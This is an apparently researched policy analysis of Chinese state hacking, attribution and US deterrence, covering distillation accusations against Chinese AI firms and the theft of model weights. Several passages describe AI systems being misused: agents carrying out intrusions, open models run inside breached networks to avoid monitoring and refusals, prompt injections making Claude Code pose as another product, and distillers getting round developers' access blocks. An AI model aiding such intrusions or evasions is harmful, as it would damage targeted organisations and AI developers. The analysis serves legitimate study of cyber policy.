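| Intrusion | When suspicion of China became public | Formal accusation | Main American response |
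|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | The day of the announcement | None | None announced |
| Equifax, 2017 | Within weeks, as one possibility | February 2020 | Charges against four members of the army |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | With the formal accusation | May 2023 | Disruption of the hijacked routers it used |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Sanctions on one company |

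### Personnel records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. Williams writes in *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* that the hackers took files from background investigations of 22 million Americans. People who apply for a security clearance must disclose their debts, relatives, foreign contacts and past drug use. The files would therefore help a foreign intelligence service spot American spies and recruit its own.

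Officials anonymously blamed China on the day of the announcement. Three weeks later James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, adding that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency, called the files a legitimate target and said the United States should be ashamed of failing to protect them.

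That July, The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration had decided against formally accusing China, partly to avoid revealing its evidence. China was already presumed responsible when John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, named it at a press briefing in 2018, and when Attorney General William Barr did so in 2020 while announcing charges over a different theft.

The United States announced no sanctions for the OPM theft. In 2017 the FBI arrested a Chinese man for supplying a rare type of malware that hackers had also used against OPM, but prosecutors did not charge him with that intrusion. China said that it had arrested some of the hackers and that the theft was an ordinary crime. China's 2015 promise to stop hacking covered only commercial targets, so it did not apply to the theft.

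Knowing who stole the files was still useful in private. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could identify them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen files. To make that decision, the agency had to know who held the files but did not have to prove it to anyone else.

### Equifax

Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken personal data on what turned out to be 147 million Americans. Press reports soon mentioned signs of Chinese involvement, but criminals were also plausible suspects, since they can sell such data. When none of it appeared for sale, more people suspected an intelligence service.

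The February 2020 indictment was therefore more informative than an accusation over OPM would have been. Prosecutors named four members of a Chinese army research institute. They alleged that the men broke into Equifax through a flaw the company had failed to fix, ran about 9,000 searches of its databases, and routed their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries.

The better evidence did not lead to a heavier penalty. The four men were in China, where the United States could not arrest them. Williams calls the indictments, taken alone, "hopelessly anemic". As he and Goldsmith did, he points to the risk of Chinese retaliation as a reason for avoiding sanctions. The two countries had signed a trade agreement less than four weeks before the charges. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims over the breach.

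Williams looks for a purpose other than deterrence. Congress had authorised the military to disrupt an active campaign of cyberattacks by China or three other countries, and he thinks a grand jury's findings might help officials show that such a campaign existed. He admits this is speculation, and it would not explain why the findings had to be public.

He also doubts that the charges were meant to enforce a rule against commercial theft. Barr said the data had economic value but could also help China develop AI tools and choose intelligence targets. The Equifax charges called customer data "proprietary business information", and a prosecutor could similarly describe a theft of model weights as commercial, but other governments might still see it as spying.

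Within a year of the indictment, hackers whom the United States and its allies later linked to the Ministry of State Security were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. The four indicted men belonged to the army, so this doesn't show that the charges had no effect there. But the Chinese government as a whole had evidently not been deterred from such operations.

### Volt Typhoon

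In May 2023 American agencies and four allies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had got into American infrastructure. According to Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), historians may come to see the warning as the moment when the US government sounded the alarm about how serious the Chinese threat had become. The New York Times reported that about three months before the warning, American intelligence agencies had found the hackers' code in Guam, which has large American bases.

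The agencies later said that the Volt Typhoon hackers had been in some networks for at least five years, and were probably preparing to disrupt power, water, transport and communications in a crisis. The warning was useful mainly because it explained how to find them. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on their victims' computers, so ordinary antivirus software would miss them. Network owners could have used this advice without knowing which country the hackers worked for.

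China denied responsibility and claimed that the United States had invented the story. But according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials indirectly admitted to the hacking at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and linked it to American support for Taiwan. If that report is right, more proof could hardly have helped deter China. China may have wanted the United States to know, since the ability to sabotage American infrastructure can't discourage the United States from defending Taiwan unless the United States knows about it. A state that had stolen model weights would gain much less from being found out.

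OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* cites Volt Typhoon as evidence that naming the culprit no longer works. It quotes the cyber policy specialist James Lewis: "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything". In the earlier inequality, *a* is close to one but *r* is close to zero. The article overstates its case by saying that nothing changes after an accusation, since it also says that the 2015 agreement brought a temporary improvement and that government warnings help companies. Lewis's narrower explanation fits better, because China had some reason to expect a penalty in 2015.

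*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly concludes that the United States has no credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. It recommends penalizing Chinese operations, but also making networks more resilient and rebuilding the government's capacity. The last two measures would help whether or not China responded to threats.

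### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

Salt Typhoon is a group that spies on telephone and internet companies. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to the Ministry of State Security. It broke into nearly all the major American carriers over several years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, and took data from presidential campaigns.

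The Wall Street Journal linked the intrusions to China in September 2024, and the US government did so formally a month later. In January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company that it said had taken part. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries described the hackers' methods and named three Chinese companies that had supplied Chinese intelligence.

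The next step would have been to sanction the ministry itself. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to do this because it did not want to upset the trade truce the two countries had reached that autumn. Reuters relayed the story in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* but could not immediately verify it, and the Treasury declined to comment to Axios.

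Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) describes what the United States hoped to get from the truce, including a steady supply of rare earths, sales of farm products and help against the fentanyl trade. It also says the administration had made no public response to Salt Typhoon, which is fair if it means penalties but overlooks the August advisory. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their treatment of China during trade talks, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were still available.

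The truce has outlasted its first year. The two governments extended it by two months at a summit in September 2026, according to The News International's *China says truce extension gives new momentum to US trade talks* (2026). In November, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. By late that month, there was no sign that Washington had revived the sanctions on the ministry. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that worries about friction with Beijing had also delayed restrictions on those companies.

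The administration may have overestimated the consequences of imposing sanctions. It imposed new chip curbs in November 2026, but China kept the truce while it waited to see how Washington would enforce them. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a leadership congress in 2027. If so, both sides have something to lose from a dispute, and an American threat might influence China more than usual. But China has kept the option of retaliating, and its restraint over chips does not show how it would react to sanctions on its main civilian intelligence agency.

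Public pressure to act has been weak. Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that officials say Salt Typhoon is still a threat, but some of them worry that public apathy has slowed efforts to secure the networks. A government loses less by doing nothing when the public is apathetic, and in the model by Edwards and colleagues this makes it less likely to blame anyone. The Federal Communications Commission had already repealed security rules it introduced because of the hack, and the Senate bill would create only voluntary standards.

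Even existing restrictions on China have had gaps. In August 2026 a congressional investigation found that three state-owned Chinese telecoms firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This does not prove that the firm helped the hackers, because internet traffic routinely crosses networks without their owners' knowledge. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who similarly object that the claims misunderstand how global communications work.

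Some of the harm could have been prevented without threatening China. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the government was warned in 2022 that weaknesses in the country's telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. T-Mobile, which had spent months looking for suspicious activity, caught the hackers early in 2024 and largely avoided a wider breach. The company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the compromised machine's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

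### Seizing the hackers' tools

The United States has been more willing to interfere with Chinese hacking tools than to punish the agencies that use them. On 26 August 2026, a month before the September summit, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two systems, QScan and QTRouter. A group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing, built and ran both. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and the Justice Department.

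QScan searched the internet for computers with known weaknesses. It had built up nearly a decade of results, so when somebody discovered a new flaw, QTFY could quickly look up which organisations had it. QScan also found poorly protected household and office devices. QTFY hijacked these to create a botnet, and QTRouter passed traffic through them to hide that it came from China. Both systems depended on domain names written into their software, which is why the seizure could disable them.

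QTFY's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and army. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), QTFY operated from May 2018 until June 2026, when it scanned an American election system and failed to get in. During that time, the United States brought the APT10 and Equifax indictments, exposed Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and took down two other Chinese botnets. None of this persuaded QTFY's customers to end the work, although they might have ordered more without these actions.

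The seizure removed tools that the hackers needed, but it would count as deterrence only if QTFY or its customers then decided to hack less. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, spoke of shaping the adversary's behaviour, but the other officials mostly emphasised that the hackers had lost their tools. The disruption also did not depend on proving China's role, because seizing the domains would have disabled the software no matter who was running it.

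The effect may not last. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) compares the three Chinese botnets that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. The KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon used, was active for nearly two years before its disruption. Raptor Train lasted from May 2020 to September 2024, and QTFY had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018. The security company Lumen found that a sister network of the KV botnet more than doubled in size after the KV botnet went down.

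Uren still thinks the disruptions are worthwhile, and the growth of one network does not prove him wrong. The hackers may have been replacing lost capacity, which would have taken time and money. But the growth is evidence against the idea that losing a botnet made them more cautious.

A second seizure better tests whether punishment deters. In October 2026 the United States seized seven domains used for scanning networks and sending deceptive emails, alleging that people working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, had operated the scanning and email tools. American officials had already accused the company of running Raptor Train, and the Treasury had sanctioned it in January 2025. A listed company with investors and ordinary customers should be easier to deter than an army unit, yet the government evidently still considered the company's hacking tools a threat 21 months after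 the sanctions.

Sanctions might still have cost the company business, and the public evidence does not show how much hacking it did before and after them. CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* reports that nobody has independently established how many networks the tools compromised. It also explains that the company could recover because seizing a domain name does not necessarily disable the servers behind it, so operators may be able to move to a new name.

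### Hacking with openly available models

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese hackers harder to trace and punish. He is concerned about models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic has records of what hackers ask Claude to do, and in 2025 it uncovered a campaign by Chinese state hackers in which Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records, and Lee says the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

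Hackers seem aware of the difference. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that, according to Google, some have installed open models on cloud networks they had broken into. This lets them avoid commercial services that might monitor them or refuse to help.

Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which discovered the attack, could not determine which model the hackers had used.

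AI can also disguise a group's style. Analysts often link attacks by their shared code or habits. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a group called SilkParasite that used seven families of malware in several programming languages. The security company Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI model the same design twice and got two programs that looked different. Uren expects such groups to recover from exposure faster because AI can help them write replacement malware. If he is right, the five months that APT1 needed to recover in 2013 are a poor estimate of how long future groups will need.

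But hackers who hide their tools well can still give themselves away in other ways, as the ones in these examples did. Bitdefender linked all seven malware families to one group, which it connected to China with medium confidence. TeamT5, a Taiwanese company, found that Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks with the help of DeepSeek and other open models, but it could still tell that those groups had ties to the state. The hacker in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) let AI agents carry out his attacks but directed them over Telegram, and researchers knew him by two of his online names.

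Lee is less convincing about punishment than about tracing. In the OPM, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon cases, American officials knew enough to blame China and chose a limited response for other reasons. The same happened with the campaign that Anthropic exposed. Anthropic's records gave investigators the kind of evidence that Lee fears losing, but by December 2025 the administration had not publicly responded. Lee's account of Taiwan also suggests that attribution is not the main problem. Officials there had little doubt where the 2.4 million daily intrusion attempts on government networks came from, but they described them to him without much alarm.

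Weaker attribution may matter little. In the earlier example, a thief gains 100 from stealing weights. If AI cut the chance of identifying the thief from 70 to 35 per cent, the expected penalty would fall from 28 to 14, both far less than the gain, so the thief would steal the weights either way. A larger danger is that AI makes theft cheaper and quicker. Google says hackers can now complete some campaigns in under six hours, which leaves defenders less time to notice.

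Making hacks harder to trace would matter more if the United States became more willing to punish them. Prosecutors and sanctions officials have to name particular people or companies, so knowing that a hacker probably works for China is not enough. Third countries would also find it easier to pass off their hacks as Chinese. Anyone can download a Chinese model, so using one is poor evidence that a hacker is Chinese. In the Taiwan case, the evidence was that the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and chose targets that interest Beijing, which an impostor could also do. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* points out that this evidence came from a single company.

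The overall effect of AI on attribution will be difficult to measure. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities. Without one, researchers cannot compare how often investigators identify hackers who use AI and hackers who do not.

The most likely thieves of model weights may already be known. Google has tracked one of the groups in its report since 2023 and says the group has targeted proprietary AI research in North America. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. If the group did steal a model, investigators might well recognise its methods, but the US government would still have to decide whether to punish China and put its supply of Chinese minerals at risk.

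## American accusations of AI theft in 2025 and 2026

The United States has not publicly accused China of stealing model weights, but it has made two similar accusations. In September 2026, three government agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had distilled American models on a huge scale. Prosecutors had by then charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about AI hardware, and a jury had convicted him after examining the evidence. Ding was one person with a start-up, whereas the six companies include some of China's leading AI developers, but much of the evidence against them is secret.

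### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They objected to the scale and concealment of this distillation and argued that it is the core of how these companies develop models.

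This is not weight theft, because the weights never left the American developers' computers.

According to the agencies, the companies got around the developers' restrictions on access from China in several ways. They bought access through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to check whether the developer had begun to degrade them deliberately.

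In the advisory, the agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax inserted instructions into its prompts to make Claude Code behave as if it were a MiniMax product. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

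SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the government's most detailed public account of the practice. But the advisory gives more detail about the accusation than about the evidence. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, dates and skills without explaining how investigators connected the queries to either company. The only source they cite is DeepSeek's own technical report, for the training cost. The agencies may have had good reasons for leaving this explanation out, since publishing account records would show distillers which of their routes investigators can see.

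Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These may be errors from combining several lists, and they do little to weaken the main claim, which the developers' own records support. But they give critics something to attack, which is the risk Egloff saw in publishing only part of the evidence.

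The agencies write only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct. The advisory is therefore better evidence about whether accusations deter companies than about whether they deter states.

The advisory calls for a coordinated response that includes allies, but no allied government signed it, although several had signed the 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon. Allies may have had less evidence of distillation, or less interest in it, because the developers it harmed were American.

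### China's defence of distillation

China responded the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, claimed that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

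The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but it mostly defended distillation instead of denying that the six companies had done it. More evidence would not settle the dispute, because the two governments disagree about whether the conduct is wrong.

The ministry's argument has some merit. CyberScoop points out that AI developers often distil other models as part of legitimate work, and that the American companies are facing lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their own training data. The use of proxies is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because a Chinese company that wanted Claude only for ordinary programming would still need a proxy to get around the regional restrictions.

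China could not defend weight theft in the same way. No country describes breaking into a company's network and copying its main product as a normal way to learn, and in 2015 China promised not to do this for commercial advantage. China would probably deny the theft instead, so evidence would matter more.

### Penalties and their stated grounds

In 2026, the American government made accusations and threats against Chinese AI companies over distillation, but the measures that restricted these companies had other official grounds.

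| 2026 | Measure | Stated ground | Direct cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House memo | Distillation | None |
| June | News that the government had held back Entity List additions, including DeepSeek | National security | None while the delay lasts |
| July | Treasury threat of sanctions | Theft of American models | None unless carried out |
| September | Joint advisory | Distillation | None, though developers may block more accounts |
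| October | Ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies | National security | Loss of federal customers |
| November | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Export control | Less access to rented computing power |

American developers made the first accusations. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax between them, according to Even Keel News (2026). Michael Kratsios's White House memo that month named no companies. China's embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

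Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences. He also warned that as detection improved, foreign companies should have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, because the threat is that the copies will be poor. The September advisory takes the same approach, recommending that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the stolen data is worth less.

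A developer can spoil an answer as it sends it, but it has less opportunity to spoil stolen weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model as it is.

The strongest penalty under discussion was being added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which American suppliers may sell only under licence. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that a committee of several government departments agreed in 2025 to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but as of June 2026 the administration had not added them.

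Listing DeepSeek would not have been a punishment for distillation. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations, and the committee made its decision before the accusations of 2026. But the delay still suggests how Washington might respond to a theft of weights. Officials had already agreed that the case against DeepSeek was good enough, but the administration held back because it was worried about friction with Beijing, and more evidence would not have removed that worry.

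On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News that the United States could sanction companies for stealing from American models, and that the administration would look at the matter "in the coming days or weeks", according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). The Treasury does not appear to have imposed any such sanctions since. The longer that remains true, the less credible a similar threat over stolen weights would be.

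Bessent also claimed that investigators were finding American "watermarks" in many Chinese models. A student model trained on another model's answers can pick up patterns that the developer planted in those answers. Such a watermark would support the accusation of distillation without showing that anyone had stolen the weights.

The October ban did impose a penalty, though probably a small one, since few federal agencies are likely to have relied on Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that Washington justified the ban on national-security grounds and that China's commerce ministry called this an excuse to suppress Chinese firms.

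The chip rule could be much more damaging. Chinese developers had been using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which let them avoid import limits. Since 19 November, using such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies has required a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Neither the ban nor the chip rule gives a company much reason to stop distilling, because both apply to Chinese companies whether or not they copied anything. Baliga and colleagues show that a penalty deters misconduct only if misconduct makes the penalty more likely. The chip rule may even encourage distillation, since a company with less computing power has more reason to save on training by copying someone else's model. Bund similarly warned that restrictions on components would encourage the theft of designs.

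Chinese officials might still regard the restrictions as partly a punishment for distillation, whatever the official grounds. But as with the sanctions on Russia, the restrictions would deter only if Washington offered to relax them once the copying stopped. It is doubtful that Washington would offer this for measures it considers necessary for national security.

### Whether the copying stopped

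The accusations in the first half of 2026 did not stop the distillation. According to International Business Times, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's February accusation covered 16 million exchanges in total. Almost all of Alibaba's alleged campaign came after the White House memo.

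Even Keel News does not list Alibaba among the companies accused by April, so Alibaba may have thought it had escaped notice. Moonshot is a better test of deterrence, because Anthropic had already accused it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot then distilled Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the accusation. CyberScoop reports that Kratsios publicly blamed Moonshot for this in June. If he and the agencies are right, Anthropic's accusation did not deter the company.

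These figures can't show whether total distillation rose or fell. They come from the victims, who count only what they detect and were probably getting better at detecting it. The models were also improving, which made them more attractive to copy. A company might have distilled even more if nobody had accused it.

The routes described in the advisory suggest that distillers adapted to being blocked. The companies would not have needed software that switches between routes, or tests for spoiled answers, if developers had left them alone. This means the developers' defences were making the copying harder without ending it. Hacking groups adapted similarly when security companies exposed their tools.

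There is no good public evidence yet on what happened after September. The developers can see the traffic but have not published comparable figures for the autumn. Even with those figures, the advisory's effect would be difficult to separate from that of better defences or the new chip rule.

The record therefore shows that accusations without penalties did not stop determined companies, but not what would have happened if the Treasury had carried out its threat in July.

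### The case against Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying files in the spring of 2022, and within weeks a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

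He pasted the contents of internal documents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial concerned 105 of these, which described the design of Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

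Google did not learn what Ding was doing in China until eight months after he had finished uploading the files. He resigned on 26 December 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that three days later the company found out he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. Google then reviewed surveillance footage and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge for him.

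Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department. The espionage charges raised the maximum penalty from 10 to 15 years a count, but also required evidence about the Chinese government.

Ding argued before the trial that he could not be guilty of espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected this argument and ruled that the law does not require such involvement.

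The law does require intent or knowledge, and prosecutors had some evidence of that. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. The Justice Department says the evidence also showed that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations build a supercomputer and develop chips. At the end of January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

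The espionage convictions failed mainly because the best evidence about the Chinese government came from after the crime that prosecutors had described to the jury. They had described it as the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but that evidence came from September and October 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later.

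Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after his contacts with the state organisations. The prosecutors might have used this download to connect the theft to China, but Chhabria did not think they had presented it to the jury as a theft. One of Ding's lawyers said the prosecutors could have solved the problem "with a few sentences". The government therefore failed to prove the connection partly because it did not argue the case properly.

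Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling that acquitted Ding of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years.

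A year in prison may deter other engineers who are thinking of taking files to a new employer, but it would do little to deter a government that wanted those files. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

### Sanctions on Ding's company and its backers

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding: his company Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three funds and holding companies linked to MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company, after Ding applied to its programme and advertised his experience with Google's internal systems.

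The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023. It provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the law three years later, in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian and two companies that had dealt in secrets stolen from an American firm (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

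The act does not require proof that a foreign government was involved, so the collapse of the espionage charges did not prevent the sanctions, which followed two months later. The State Department had to identify a significant theft and someone who benefited from it, and the surviving convictions established the theft.

The penalties are fairly mild. They mainly bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing dealings.

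The ban may make little difference to Zhisuan, whose founder faces prison. MiraclePlus has more to lose, because it invests in many start-ups and might want American money for them. Other Chinese investors may now look more carefully at where a founder's technology came from. If so, the sanctions could do more than Ding's sentence to deter this kind of theft, because an engineer who can't raise money has less use for stolen designs.

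China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. It denied that China's achievements in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. Unlike in its reply about distillation, the ministry did not defend the conduct as normal.

### One engineer and six companies

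The United States has punished the people around Ding but has not, so far, punished the six companies for distillation. One explanation is that a jury had convicted Ding, which gave the State Department a finding it could rely on, while the case against the six companies had never been tested in public.

The law may have mattered as much as the evidence. Ding took secret documents, which is plainly theft of trade secrets. A distiller collects answers that the developer sells to its customers, and those are harder to call secret. Even with perfect evidence of distillation, the agencies might have had no obvious way to use the 2023 act.

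Another possible reason is the importance of the accused. Sanctions on a start-up and its early investor were unlikely to endanger the trade truce, which the two countries had just extended, but sanctions on Alibaba or DeepSeek would have been much riskier. The delayed Entity List additions support this explanation, because they had a different legal basis and officials had already approved them. However, two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

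Stealing model weights would be theft in the ordinary sense, as in Ding's case, but the beneficiary might be one of China's largest technology companies or the Chinese army. The legal case for a penalty would be stronger than it is for distillation, but imposing one would carry just as much political risk.

The government would also find it harder to get the kind of evidence that convicted Ding. The FBI could arrest him because he lived in California, and investigators could examine his laptop and cloud account. They might be able to do the same if an employee smuggled out a model's weights. But if hackers working from China copied the weights, they would probably never stand trial, and the government would have to rely on an indictment never tested at trial or on an advisory like the one in September.

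Proving theft in court is also slow. Almost three years passed between Google's discovery of Ding's Chinese company and the sanctions. If Chinese developers are seven to ten months behind, a stolen model would have lost most of its commercial advantage by then, and the company that used it could already have profited. The agencies took only months to accuse Moonshot over Fable 5, but they imposed no penalty.

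## Punishment or protection for model weights

The United States has not announced what it would do if a foreign state stole a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Gil Gekker and 11 co-authors, recommends that it adopt a national AI deterrence strategy. RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security for making weights harder to steal. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both publications, so the two approaches are hardly in competition. But they place different burdens on different people, and would have different effects on a state that badly wanted the weights.

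### A national AI deterrence strategy

Private companies own most frontier models. Gekker and colleagues point out that the US government has made no clear commitment to protect these models or punish anyone who attacks them, so a foreign state might reasonably consider stealing weights an acceptable risk. If the United States then retaliated anyway, it would suffer the consequences of a confrontation without having deterred the theft.

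The strategy would combine a largely classified policy to guide government agencies' responses with a shorter and vaguer public declaration. It would cover theft, sabotage and the coercion of AI companies' staff. The National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments would have to agree on it, but no office is responsible for bringing them together.

Agreeing on a policy before a theft would save time afterward, but it might not make punishment much more likely. Several departments had already agreed to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, but the administration held back, and a president could set aside a classified policy just as easily.

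More serious acts would draw heavier penalties. Gekker and colleagues mention economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, but leave matching responses to acts for later research. They advise against publishing a rigid list, because the government needs room to deal with cases it did not foresee. Weight theft would be hard to place on such a scale, since the damage depends on what the thief does with the model, which may not be clear for months. The scale would also need a penalty for failed attempts, or a state could keep trying until it succeeded.

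Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can generally trace major hacking operations, often to a specific group, but finds it harder to establish publicly credible proof, which leaves the culprit room to deny responsibility. The strategy would therefore have to specify how the government acts on its own judgement when the accused disputes it. For example, the government could require less certainty for a private warning than for sanctions on a large company.

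A public declaration could also backfire, because by promising to retaliate for stolen weights, the United States would tell other states that the weights are worth stealing and perhaps that their owners cannot protect them. This risk is probably small with China, which already knows how valuable frontier models are and can read developers' admissions about their security. The risk would be greater if the declaration named particular models or buildings, which is another reason to keep it short.

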